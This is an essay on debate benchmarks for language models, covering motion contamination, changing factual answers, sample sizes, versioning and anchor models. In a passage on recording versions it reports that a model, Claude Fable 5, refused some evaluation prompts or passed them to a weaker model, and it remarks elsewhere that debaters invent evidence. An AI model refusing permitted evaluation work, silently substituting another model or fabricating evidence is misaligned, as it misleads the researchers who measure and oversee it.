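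A withheld motion also stops being fully secret once a researcher runs a debate on it through a commercial service, because the motion, the info slide and the speeches go to the companies that provide the debater and judge models. Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* that further training can contaminate a model even after its release. A contract that forbids training on the debates reduces the risk. Running models with downloadable weights on the researcher's own computers avoids it, but rules out many of the strongest models.

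Live search is a more immediate problem. A debater with a search engine can look up a recent ruling and read the commentary during the debate, so a motion's date offers no protection. Once a motion is public, the debater may also find the motion itself, with any transcripts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, using medical exams and models that search the web before they answer. The main system they tested found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions on MedMCQA, an older exam, and for about 1% on MedXpertQA, a newer one. When it found such a page, it answered correctly at least 95% of the time on most of the exams.

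The effect on overall scores was smaller, at up to 4%, partly because the system could answer many of the questions anyway. Debaters might benefit more, since a page of arguments can help even if it doesn't mention the motion. Wang and colleagues recommend blocking models from pages that contain test material and logging every search. For a debate, the researcher could give both sides the same fixed collection of documents, which would also stop a debater from typing a withheld motion into a public search engine.

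Obscure motions may test reading comprehension more than argument. The crane motion needs only a few facts, but a motion about an invented country with two parliaments, a water court and a rotating monarchy would favor the model that best kept track of the details. Researchers can check for this by asking each model factual questions about the info slide before the debate. If the models that lost had often answered that the crane could lift all 60 boats, the slide needs to be simpler. The WUDC checklist has a similar warning about motions that need a huge amount of detail before the debate can begin.

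### How many new motions a comparison needs

A researcher who has both public and new motions can compare a model's win rates on them. Suppose a model wins 60% of its debates on 300 public motions and 54% on 100 new ones, with one debate per motion and the same opponent throughout. The gap is 6 points, and its standard error is

√(0.60 × 0.40/300 + 0.54 × 0.46/100) ≈ 0.057

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −5 to 17 points. The model may have gained a great deal from exposure to the public motions, or nothing.

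To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 6 points, the researcher would need about this many independent motions in each set:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.54 × 0.46) / 0.06² ≈ 1,060

Few researchers could write and test 1,060 new motions. Running more debates on each motion would take less work. If the model's true win rate varies between motions with a standard deviation of 15 points, ten debates per motion would reduce the number of motions needed to about 195 in each set.

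Pairing can reduce it further. The researcher writes a new version of each public motion, keeping the type of conflict and the amount of information similar, and has the model argue the same side in both. If q is the share of pairs in which the two versions have different winners, the number of pairs needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − 0.06²) / 0.06²

If the results in a pair are unrelated, q is about 0.49 and the researcher still needs about 1,060 pairs. If only 20% of pairs have different winners, about 430 are enough. With single debates, q is unlikely to be that low, because a model with a 60% chance of winning would get different results in 48% of pairs even if it debated the identical motion twice. Pairing therefore works best when each motion is debated several times. In the example with ten debates per motion, pairing would reduce the number needed from 195 motions in each set to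 about 97 pairs, provided that whatever makes a public motion easy or hard for the model carries over fully to the new version.

A reliable gap could still have causes other than exposure. The new motions may be less balanced, which pulls win rates toward 50%. A model that wins 60% of debates on balanced motions would win only about 54% if every new motion favored one side by 2 in log-odds, and that drop would account for the whole gap in the example. The opponent may also have been exposed to material about the public motions, so the gap measures only how much more the model gained than its opponent.

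Pairing helps with balance only if the two versions are equally lopsided, which researchers can check with trial debates. They also have to decide how much to change. If the new version stays close to the smartphone ban, the model can reuse most of its memorized case, so the gap between the two results will understate how much the model gained from memorization. The model can reuse much less of that case for the crane motion, but that motion may also be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

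## Factual motions whose correct answers change

The recorded answer to a motion can become wrong even if the motion never leaks, as progress in AI shows. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goal the player must work out without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on an adapted one. Faisal (2026) also stresses this difference in *ARC Prize 2026*. The correct answer to the motion "An AI model has scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-3" was therefore no in March and yes by November.

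### The dates behind a score

The score of a factual debate depends on when the researcher recorded the answer, when the training data of each debater and the judge ends, and when the debate takes place. These dates almost never coincide. The score is fair only if the correct answer is the same on all of them or the researcher tells the debaters and the judge what has changed.

Suppose that models debate the ARC-AGI-3 motion in December 2026, with PRO arguing that a model has passed 50%.

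| Recorded answer | Debaters' knowledge | Judge's knowledge | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, from March | Current | Current | The judge correctly picks PRO, and the test counts an error |
| No, from March | Ends in spring | Ends in spring | The judge wrongly picks CON, and the test counts a success |
| Yes, from December | PRO's ends in spring | Current | PRO has no evidence for the true side |
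| Yes, from December | Current | Ends in spring | The judge may think PRO invented the new scores |

In the first row, the test penalizes PRO for being up to date. In a study of whether debate leads judges to the truth, PRO will even look like a persuasive liar. The problem in the second row is the hardest to notice because the debaters and the judge all agree with the record. In the last row, the judge has some reason for doubt, since debaters do invent evidence.

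A model with outdated knowledge can also answer correctly by luck. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the most recent Emmy for best drama series. *Succession* had won it and had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could have named the right show. The paper also found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had seen some information from after their stated cutoffs.

### Why a recorded answer needs changing

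The correct answer to a factual motion can change, as it did when models improved at ARC-AGI-3. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a test from 2023 that gives China as the most populous country. That answer was right when the researchers recorded it, but India has since overtaken China.

Sometimes the evidence about a motion changes but the correct answer doesn't. The Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems, was open for years until OpenAI released a computer-checked proof in October 2026. The proof didn't change the answer to "The Unique Games Conjecture is true", which was always yes, but nobody could have recorded that answer with confidence in September. The correct answer to "Nobody has proved the Unique Games Conjecture" did change, from yes to no. A debater whose training data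 ends that summer will probably treat the conjecture as open in both debates.

A recorded answer can also be wrong from the start. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organization behind ARC-AGI-3 revised five published metrics after GPT-6 Astra's launch in September. A correction like this changes the record even though nothing new has happened.

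Finally, the motion may not make clear which date it refers to. For example, "The best AI models score below 10% on ARC-AGI-3" was true in the spring and false in the autumn. Without a date, PRO can defend the motion with accurate results from the spring while CON attacks it with accurate results from the autumn.

### The same model with different scores

The ARC-AGI-3 motions need to specify a setup as well as a date, because the score depends on both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one.

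The motion "GPT-6 Astra scores above 50% on ARC-AGI-3" has no single answer, even on one day, because the score depends on the amount of reasoning as well as the setup. On the standard setup, the model scored above 50% at the three highest of six reasoning settings and below 40% at the other three. With the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

Changing the test setup can also reverse which of two models scores higher. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, well behind Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with two extra settings. The two GPT-5.6 Sol scores may not cover the same games, since the second is nearly five times the first, while the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims a threefold gain.

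François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use if the company reports them along with the cost, but he rejects setups built specifically for the test. A motion writer only needs to name the setup, not decide which is fairer. For example, "In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup" is false, but it would be true if it named the adapted setup.

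### How many recorded answers are out of date

Jiang and colleagues measured this for five widely used factual tests. A language model picked out the questions whose answers could change, and a program searched the web for the current answers in July 2025. The last column of the table is the share of questions whose answers could change, multiplied by the share of those questions with outdated answers.

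| Test | Year | Questions that can change | Outdated share of those | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

BoolQ is the closest to a set of factual motions because all its questions have yes-or-no answers, but its figure for outdated answers is probably too high. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's changeable questions. These current answers contradicted the recorded ones on 17.1% of the changeable questions and matched them on 60.7%, where the recorded answers were therefore still correct. If these figures come from the same run, at most 39.3% of the recorded answers to changeable questions can be outdated, which is 5.4% of the whole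 test.

The other figures are also approximate. In a manual check of 105 search results, 89.5% were accurate. Judging by the accuracy published for another check, about one in six of the questions that the model flagged as changeable were not changeable.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how often a test penalizes a model for giving an up-to-date answer. This happened on 17% to 24% of the changeable questions for GPT-4o mini, depending on the test, but on only 9% to 11% for Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model released two months later. Outdated answer keys therefore lower the better-informed model's score more, which can distort a ranking.

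Background material can also go out of date. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage. Without the passages, Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the changeable questions agreed with current facts more often than with the recorded answers, by 2.7 percentage points. When the model was given the passages, its answers agreed more often with the recorded answers, by 12.2 points. An old info slide could mislead debaters in the same way, even if their knowledge is current.

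### What outdated answers do to accuracy

In a motion with two possible answers, a wrong record turns a correct verdict into an error and an incorrect verdict into a success. Let a be the judge's true accuracy and e the share of recorded answers that have reversed. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of motion, the measured accuracy is

m = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A judge that is right 85% of the time, on a set in which 10% of the answers have reversed, gets

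m = 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78

The researcher would report 78%. A perfect judge would score 90%, while a judge that guesses would still score 50%. The measured difference between any two judges is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e, here 0.8, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8.

A researcher who knows e can recover the true accuracy:

a = (m − e)/(1 − 2e) = (0.78 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.85

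This correction fails if the judge's knowledge is out of date, because it then makes mistakes on the same motions that have wrong records. For example, two judges could both be right on 85% of the unchanged motions, but one is also right on 85% of the changed motions while the other always gives the old answer.

| Judge | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date | 85.0% | 78.0% |
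| Out of date | 76.5% | 86.5% |

The worse judge now scores 8.5 points higher, so a researcher choosing a judge from these results would pick the one whose knowledge dates from when the test was written.

An outdated recorded answer affects rankings of debaters much less than it affects measurements of whether the judge found the truth. If the judge only names the better debater and the models swap sides, each model defends the outdated answer once.

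### Filtering out fast-changing questions

One precaution is to leave out questions whose answers are likely to change soon. Vu and colleagues divided the 600 questions in their test, FreshQA, into four categories. Answers to never-changing questions almost never change, answers to slow-changing questions typically change over several years, and answers to fast-changing questions typically change within a year or less. False-premise questions assume something untrue. An example is the question of which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play.

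A question can move between categories. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise when Vu and colleagues wrote it, but would become fast-changing if he married again.

Kim and colleagues used the first three categories to filter the public debates in their study of how models' arguments converge, so that they would not mistake a difference in training cutoffs for a difference in argument. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each labeled every debate question, and the researchers dropped any question that either model labeled fast-changing. They told the models to imagine a thoughtful person answering the question today and again later, and to judge whether the answer would differ in substance. A reference to recent news was not enough to make a question fast-changing.

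Letting either model exclude a question makes sense if wrongly keeping a question is worse than wrongly dropping it. But the filter keeps slow-changing questions, and many of the debates are years old, so some answers have had time to change. Kim and colleagues therefore also told the essay-writing models to imagine it was the original publication date and not to argue from hindsight. Later events could still influence a model's essay even if the essay doesn't mention them.

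Predicting how soon an answer will change is also difficult. In *How often do Answers Change?*, Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026) sorted 4,031 questions into 12 classes, from "within an hour" to "never." The best of six models chose the exact class 52% of the time and came within one class 79% of the time. Another model assigned the labels, and people agreed with them on only 76% of a sample, so some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels.

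For 28% of the questions, the rate of change depended on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table can change hourly during the Games but stays the same between them. AI records can also change at uneven rates. Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the best ARC-AGI-3 score by a general-purpose model rose from 0.43% to 1.5% and then to 7.8% within about three months. By early September it was 62.7% on the standard setup. Someone labeling the 50% motion in March could reasonably have called it slow-changing.

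### Repeating a study of 100 claims

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues shows what repeating a factual debate test would require. Their 100 pairs of true and false statements cover ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each participant chose a statement, read the debate and chose again.

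After debate, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 switched to the true statement and four switched away from it. Among 80 people who questioned a single advisor instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Most of the gain from debate came from people who started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while accuracy among the rest rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

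Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the stronger judges had little to gain because their training data probably already contained the facts.

Anyone repeating the study in 2028 would first have to recheck the statements, since some will age much better than others.

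| Statement recorded as true | What could change |
|---|---|
| The United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s | Nothing, short of a historical correction |
| A European fusion reactor achieved a record-breaking 59 megajoules | After a new record, readers may disagree about "record-breaking" |
| The US Army is working on bioprinting to treat injured soldiers | The project could end |
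| McKinsey estimates 2,000 to 5,000 operational quantum computers by 2030 | McKinsey could revise its estimate |
| Scientists are decades away from creating fully mirrored organisms | Research could move faster than expected |

Some answers may already need correcting, because no experts in these fields checked the statements. For example, the study treats as true the general belief that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. That depends on what counts as an organ, and a specialist might judge this differently.

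If a tenth of the answers had reversed and nobody noticed, the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% would appear as a rise from 43.0% to 56.1%. The measured gain would shrink from 16.3 points to about 13, and detecting it would take roughly 50% more participants.

Correct answers would not be enough to make the new results comparable to the original ones. By 2028 the public may know more about quantum computers, which would raise accuracy before the debate and leave less room for improvement. A newer model might also argue better than Claude Opus 4.5. Researchers could keep the debaters constant by showing the original transcripts to new participants, as long as they left out pairs whose answers had changed. A second group could then read debates between newer models on the same pairs. Newer model judges would be harder to compare, because Carro and colleagues have published their data and later models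 may have trained on it.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Put a date in the motion | Records, officeholders and other facts that change | Doesn't fix an answer that was wrong from the start |
| Give the answer an expiry date | Facts that change on a known schedule | Someone has to guess how long the answer will last |
| Recheck before each run | Small sets, or sets that people use rarely | Takes work, and automatic checks make mistakes |
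| Rescore old runs | Correcting a bad answer | Can't change what the debaters argued |
| Remove the motion | Motions with no clear answer | Leaves fewer motions, mostly on stable facts |

Adding a date to the motion is the easiest remedy and should usually come first, because it keeps the correct answer from changing. For example, "By March 31, 2026, an AI model had scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-3" will still be false in 2030. However, the debaters and the judge need instructions to ignore later results, and the motion gradually becomes a question about the past whose answer new models may have memorized.

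FreshQA gives each question an expected date for its next review, which is a form of expiry date. Vu and colleagues also advise researchers to run the test soon after each update. For ARC-AGI-3, however, a one-year expiry date set in March 2026 would have been about six months too late.

Rechecking catches such surprises, but a researcher who automates it shouldn't accept every new answer. Suppose that five of 100 recorded answers are outdated and that a search program gets 90% of answers right, about the accuracy Jiang and colleagues measured. Its answers would differ from the record on about 14 motions, and the record would be right on nine or ten of them. Accepting all the changes would leave about ten wrong answers instead of five. It is better to have a person check the 14 disagreements, which would catch most of the outdated answers with far less work than checking all 100.

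Whether to rescore old debates depends on why the answer changed. If the world changed, verdicts from before the change should keep their scores. If the original answer was a mistake, every run needs rescoring. If new evidence changed the answer, the choice is less straightforward. After the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a researcher can count how many earlier judges picked the right side, but a judge that picked the other side in September had not overlooked a known proof. An ambiguous motion has no correct score until someone rewrites it, and the old debates may not fit the new version. Rescoring therefore requires a record of each verdict, the date of the debate and the reason the answer changed.

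Some debates can't be rescored fairly. If the official answer to one of Cao and Zhao's exam questions turns out to be wrong, the alternative CON invented may be wrong too, in which case neither verdict would be correct.

Removing every motion whose correct answer might change would avoid most of this work, but the remaining motions would mostly concern stable, widely published facts that model judges have probably already learned.

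## Revising a motion set across model generations

Correcting answers or removing motions changes the test, so ratings from before and after may not be comparable. But if the test stays the same, later models may have trained on its motions, and developers who check their scores on it for years may raise those scores without improving their models' debating in general. Researchers therefore have to decide when to change a motion set and how to compare results across the change.

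### Project Debater's 78 motions

Well before today's debate tests, IBM's team measured Project Debater's progress on the same 78 motions for years. This created a risk of overfitting, where developers' choices come to suit the test motions in particular.

A team's score on a fixed set of motions can rise without its system improving, even if no one cheats. Suppose a team tries 20 changes to its system, none of which helps, and each moves the average rating on a five-point scale up or down by about 0.05 by chance. The best of the 20 will typically seem to add about 0.09 points. If the team keeps that change, its score rises on the 78 motions but not on others. Over several years of such choices, the false gains can add up.

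IBM's team checked for overfitting by testing the system on 36 independent motions and judged that any effect was small. That is reassuring, but the comparison was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. Slonim reports in *Project Debater* that the system's average rating was above 3 out of 5 on 96% of the 78 motions in the main evaluation and at least 4 on 64%. If these averages roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.7. A comparison with the 36 other motions would then have a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, assuming that people rated both sets in the same way. It would probably reveal a drop of half a point but could easily miss a drop of 0.1.

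The 36 motions were informative because the team had not spent years tuning the system to them. If IBM had kept using them every few months, they would have developed the same problem as the original 78. The team separated its motions more strictly for the component that finds evidence in news articles. Liat Ein-Dor's part of the IBM tutorial *Advances in Debating Technologies* describes 100 test motions for measuring the finished component, in addition to the motions for training and development. Developers can look at the development motions freely as long as they rarely look at the test motions.

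IBM had one system and knew how its own team had built it, but public debate tests rank models from many companies, whose training data is mostly secret and changes with every release. A single check on new motions can't rule out contamination in all these models, so researchers need to repeat it for each generation.

### A live benchmark with public transcripts

In June 2026, Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark had 35 rated models and 683 public topics, which Mazur divided into 466 mixed, 151 normative and 66 empirical ones. The debate transcripts were also public. Mazur described the benchmark as live, not frozen, so ratings from different months may come from slightly different tests.

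For example, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter about AI leaderboards, reported in March that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had entered at the top with a rating of 1617.5. By June it was fourth, with 1618.4. The simplest explanation is that three stronger models had joined and little else had changed. Several small changes could also have canceled out, because Bradley-Terry ratings depend on the other models in the fit and on where the researcher sets the zero point. Outsiders could find out which happened if they had dated copies of the topics, results and fitting method.

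Later models could learn a great deal from the transcripts. Even one side swap per topic would produce 1,366 transcripts, with two complete cases for each side of every topic. Unlike newspaper columns, these cases address the exact wording of the topic and answer an opponent. If a later model also trains on the judges' verdicts, it could learn which arguments those judges reward, and this might help it on topics outside the set.

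This is only a way that contamination could happen. It isn't evidence that any of the 35 models gained from the transcripts.

Mazur's side swaps correct for topics that favor PRO or CON, but they don't remove the advantage of a model that has read good cases for both sides. The newest models are the most likely to have this advantage, and they are also likely to be better debaters. A steady rise in the top rating could therefore come from better debating, exposure to the transcripts, or both.

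Side swaps also don't ensure that every model faces the same topics. Thirty-five models form 595 pairs, and having every pair debate every topic from both sides would take 812,770 debates, so any practical schedule uses a small sample. If one model debates mostly older topics and another mostly new ones, their ratings may differ because of exposure to the topics, even though each match was fair.

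Researchers could test for contamination by comparing a model's results on motions published before and after its training cutoff. They would need to know when each motion and transcript became public.

### What a version has to record

A version of a motion set includes more than the motions themselves. Changing any of the items below can change who wins, so the researcher should record them all and give the set a new version number when one changes.

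| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The exact motion, including any translation | "Confiscate" and "store" may favor different sides |
| Background facts | The full info slide and its sources | A phone ban that includes lunch breaks is a different proposal |
| Answers and dates | For factual motions, the answer, the date it applies to, and the last check | An old answer can penalize an up-to-date model |
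| Judge | The exact model and settings, or how the researcher recruited people | A new judge may prefer different speeches |
| Prompts | All instructions to debaters and judges, including speech limits | Longer speeches leave more room for remembered facts |
| Tools | Whether debaters can search, and which documents they can read | A search can find material that a model never trained on |
| Release dates | When the motion first went to a commercial service, when its wording became public, and when its transcripts did | A model may have seen the wording but not the speeches |

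The researcher should also record which model wrote each speech, because the model named on the account may not have written them all. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. If the model changed halfway through a debate, one model could end up defending another's opening speech.

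A public log of changes helps readers interpret ratings. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) records updates to Android Bench, a test of AI models. On July 8 its maintainers added eight models, archived six, and moved the test to a new software framework. The log shows anyone comparing June and July scores that the software changed as well as the models. In a debate test, a change like this would be a good reason to rerun some of the archived models, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a difference in ratings came from the software or the models.

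### Three replacement schedules

Researchers can replace the whole set at once, replace a fixed share of it at regular intervals, or keep a stable core and change the rest.

| Schedule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | Every model in a version faces the same motions | No motions link one version to the next |
| Rolling replacement | No motion stays in use for long | Models tested months apart face different sets |
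| Stable core with a changing part | The core allows direct comparisons over several years | The core ages, especially if it is public |

Replacing the whole set suits a test that reports results once a year. All the motions can come from after the same date, and researchers can publish the old set when the new one comes into use. But if 300 new motions are more lopsided than the old ones, every rating is affected at once.

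With rolling replacement, problems like this develop gradually and are easier to overlook. If researchers replace a sixth of the motions every month, as LiveBench does with its questions, two models tested three months apart share only half of their motions, and two tested six months apart share none. A single leaderboard that mixes these results may look more consistent than it is. Researchers can avoid this by saving a numbered copy of the motion set each month and rerunning some older models on it.

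A stable core lets researchers compare a 2026 model and a 2028 model on the same 100 motions, but if those motions are public, the 2028 model may have trained on them. Using a public core to adjust the new ratings would then carry the effect of exposure into every later version of the set. A public core is better used to measure exposure, by comparing results on it with results on new motions.

A test that has to last through several generations of models probably works best with a withheld core of motions and a public part that changes. Outsiders can examine the public motions for bias, and the core provides a more stable comparison between generations. Researchers should still limit how often they run the core and how precisely they report its results, because developers who receive a score after every change can tune a model to a hidden test.

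### When to retire a motion

Publication is the simplest reason to retire a motion, but it doesn't affect all models equally. A motion published in June 2026 is still new to a model whose training ended that March. Researchers can keep the motion for comparisons among such models and exclude it from any comparison that includes a model with a later cutoff. The case for retiring a motion is stronger when debate transcripts are published than when only its wording is, because transcripts contain arguments that a model can memorize.

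Lopsided results are another reason to retire a motion. A workable rule is to have a model debate itself 50 times on the motion and retire it if either side wins at least 45 debates. If PRO's true chance of winning is 95%, this rule will retire the motion about 96% of the time. If PRO's true chance is 73%, which is lopsided but still usable, PRO will reach 45 wins only about once in 300 tries. The researcher should repeat the check with a different model before removing the motion, because the first model may have learned one side's arguments better.

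The decision to remove a motion shouldn't depend on which model wins debates on it. A researcher who removes motions because a favorite model does badly on them will raise that model's rating, even if each removal seems reasonable by itself.

Factual motions may also need to be retired when their answers change, unless adding a date fixes the problem. In the LLM Debate Benchmark, this could apply to the 66 empirical topics and any mixed topics that depend on a changing fact. A normative topic may also need a new info slide if a law it describes has changed.

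The last reason to retire motions is a growing gap between results on old and new ones. Suppose three successive models are rated 5, 25 and 60 points higher on the old motions than on the new ones, with both sets on the same scale. If models trained before the old motions became public show no such gap, exposure to the old motions is a plausible cause. The researcher should then retire them as a group, because individual motions rarely have enough results to show a gap. With 20 debates on a motion, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

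Researchers can publish retired motions with their transcripts so that critics can check the old results. The replacements should not be close copies, because Spiesberger and colleagues' results on exams suggest that training on the published motions could also help a model with similar ones.

### Linking two versions with older models

To compare ratings across two versions of the motion set, researchers can run some older models, called anchor models, on both. Because these models stay the same, a shift in all of their ratings suggests that the scale has changed.

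*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a similar method for exam questions. Every model in the study answers every question, and the shared results put different subsets of questions on one scale. People rarely have time for this. A model with fixed weights can retake a test without remembering the first attempt, so anchor models are easy to reuse as long as researchers can still run them.

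Suppose two anchors have these ratings on two versions of a debate test:

| Model | Version one | Version two | Version two plus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker anchor | 1500 | 1480 | 1500 |
| Stronger anchor | 1600 | 1580 | 1600 |
| New model | 1700 | 1620 | 1640 |

Both anchors are 20 points lower on version two, so the researcher adds 20 to every version-two rating. This returns the anchors to their version-one ratings without changing the gap between any two models. The new model's linked rating is then 1640, 60 points below its version-one rating.

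If the ratings use the chess convention, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, the new model would be expected to beat the stronger anchor 64% of the time on version one and 56% on version two. This difference is large enough to investigate.

Adding a constant works here because the anchors are 100 points apart on both versions. If they had scored 1480 and 1560 on version two, the gap would have shrunk to 80 points. Each version-two point would then have equaled 1.25 version-one points, and the new model's 1620 would have converted to 1500 + 1.25 × 140 = 1675. Adding the anchors' average shift of 30 points would have given 1650 and exaggerated the drop.

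A constant adjustment isn't always enough to convert scores between versions of a test. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) examined two versions of METR's time-horizon test, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. For the seven models with results on both versions, the scores were related by a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, so a doubling on one version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the other. The slope was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39, and leaving out one model at a time moved it between 1.13 and 1.28.

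Two anchors are therefore too few, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly, even if one anchor is unreliable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* recommends choosing shared models or questions from across the previous range of scores and from different model families. In the example, the new model's 1700 lies above both anchors, so linking its rating means assuming that the scale behaves the same way at that level. A third anchor near 1700 would be more useful than another near 1550.

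Linking also can't make two different tests equivalent. The same paper treats the change from MMLU to MMLU-Pro as a comparison between tests, not a simple revision, because MMLU-Pro has different questions, more demanding reasoning and a different set of answer options. A debate researcher who replaces value motions with factual ones has the same problem, because the ratings may measure something new even if the anchors' average matches perfectly.

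If no models can debate on both versions, shared judging criteria might link the two sets of ratings. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) does this for documents that a language model has ranked separately for different search queries. It keeps the order from each ranking and uses criteria common to all the queries to set the scale and zero point. In debates, a judge could score every speech in both versions with the same checklist. This would work only if the judge were equally strict on old and new motions. Stretching each version's ratings to a fixed range, such as 1300 to 1700, would be worse, because the best model of every generation would score 1700 however much debating had improved.

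### Choosing anchors that have not seen version one

The anchors' training data should end before version one became public. Otherwise, their exposure to it can hide a newer model's. In the example, the new model leads the stronger anchor by 100 points on version one and by 40 on version two. If the anchors had also gained 60 points from training on version one, the new model would have led by 40 on both versions. The linked drop would have been zero, even though all three models had gained from contamination.

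Researchers should use an anchor model's training cutoff rather than its release date, and leave a margin of several months, since training can continue until shortly before release. They also have to make sure that neither the anchors nor the new model was trained on version two of the motion set, which is easiest if that version is new or has been withheld.

Even ideal anchors show only the effect of publishing version one, not the effect of older newspaper columns that help the models on both versions.

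Models with downloadable weights make the best anchors because researchers can save an exact copy. Companies can change or withdraw hosted models. Anthropic, for example, temporarily withdrew its newest Claude models in June 2026. But the strongest models are often available only as hosted models.

Anchors also become too weak. A model that leads an anchor by 800 points wins about 99% of their debates, so even hundreds of debates give only a rough estimate of the gap. For the next link, researchers then need stronger anchors whose training ended before version two became public. Each link adds error. If every link has an independent error of about 20 points, a comparison across four links has an error of about 40 points.

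### Explaining a 60-point drop

The first step is to check whether chance could explain the drop. If the new model debated the two anchors 200 times in total on each version, the drop would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 73 points, even if the anchors' ratings were exact, so a true drop of zero would be quite possible. With 800 debates on each version, the margin would be about 37 points, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. Debates on the same motion tend to go the same way, so the real margins would be somewhat wider.

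The transcripts may show that the new model refused to argue some of the version-two motions, or that its provider passed them to a weaker model, as happened with Claude Fable 5. If most of the drop comes from a few motions, on biology or hacking for example, and the speeches on them are refusals, the drop is weak evidence of memorization.

The effect of changing the judge is also easy to check. If version two uses a different judge, the researcher can have that judge score the saved transcripts from version one. A 60-point drop when only the judge changes can't come from the new motions. But if the judge stays the same and a developer has tuned a model to score well with it, that advantage will carry over to version two and the link won't detect it.

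Lopsided motions would push the models' ratings closer together. In the example, the anchors stay 100 points apart, which is evidence against a general compression of ratings. But version two might still contain more of the kinds of motion that the new model does poorly on. Comparing results separately for policy, value and factual motions would help, as would checking whether the new model misunderstood the info slides.

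The provider may also have changed the model between the two tests. To check, the researcher can rerun a sample of version-one motions alongside version two. If the rating on those old motions has also fallen to about 1640, the new motions aren't the cause of the drop.

The most informative check is possible only if the researcher withheld some of version one's motions from the start. Suppose the new model scores 1700 on the public motions and 1640 on the withheld ones, while the anchors score the same on both. If the two sets of motions are similar in subject and balance, the new model probably had an advantage on the public ones, from its training data or its developer's tuning. The researcher should then report 1640 and stop using the public motions from version one for models of that generation.
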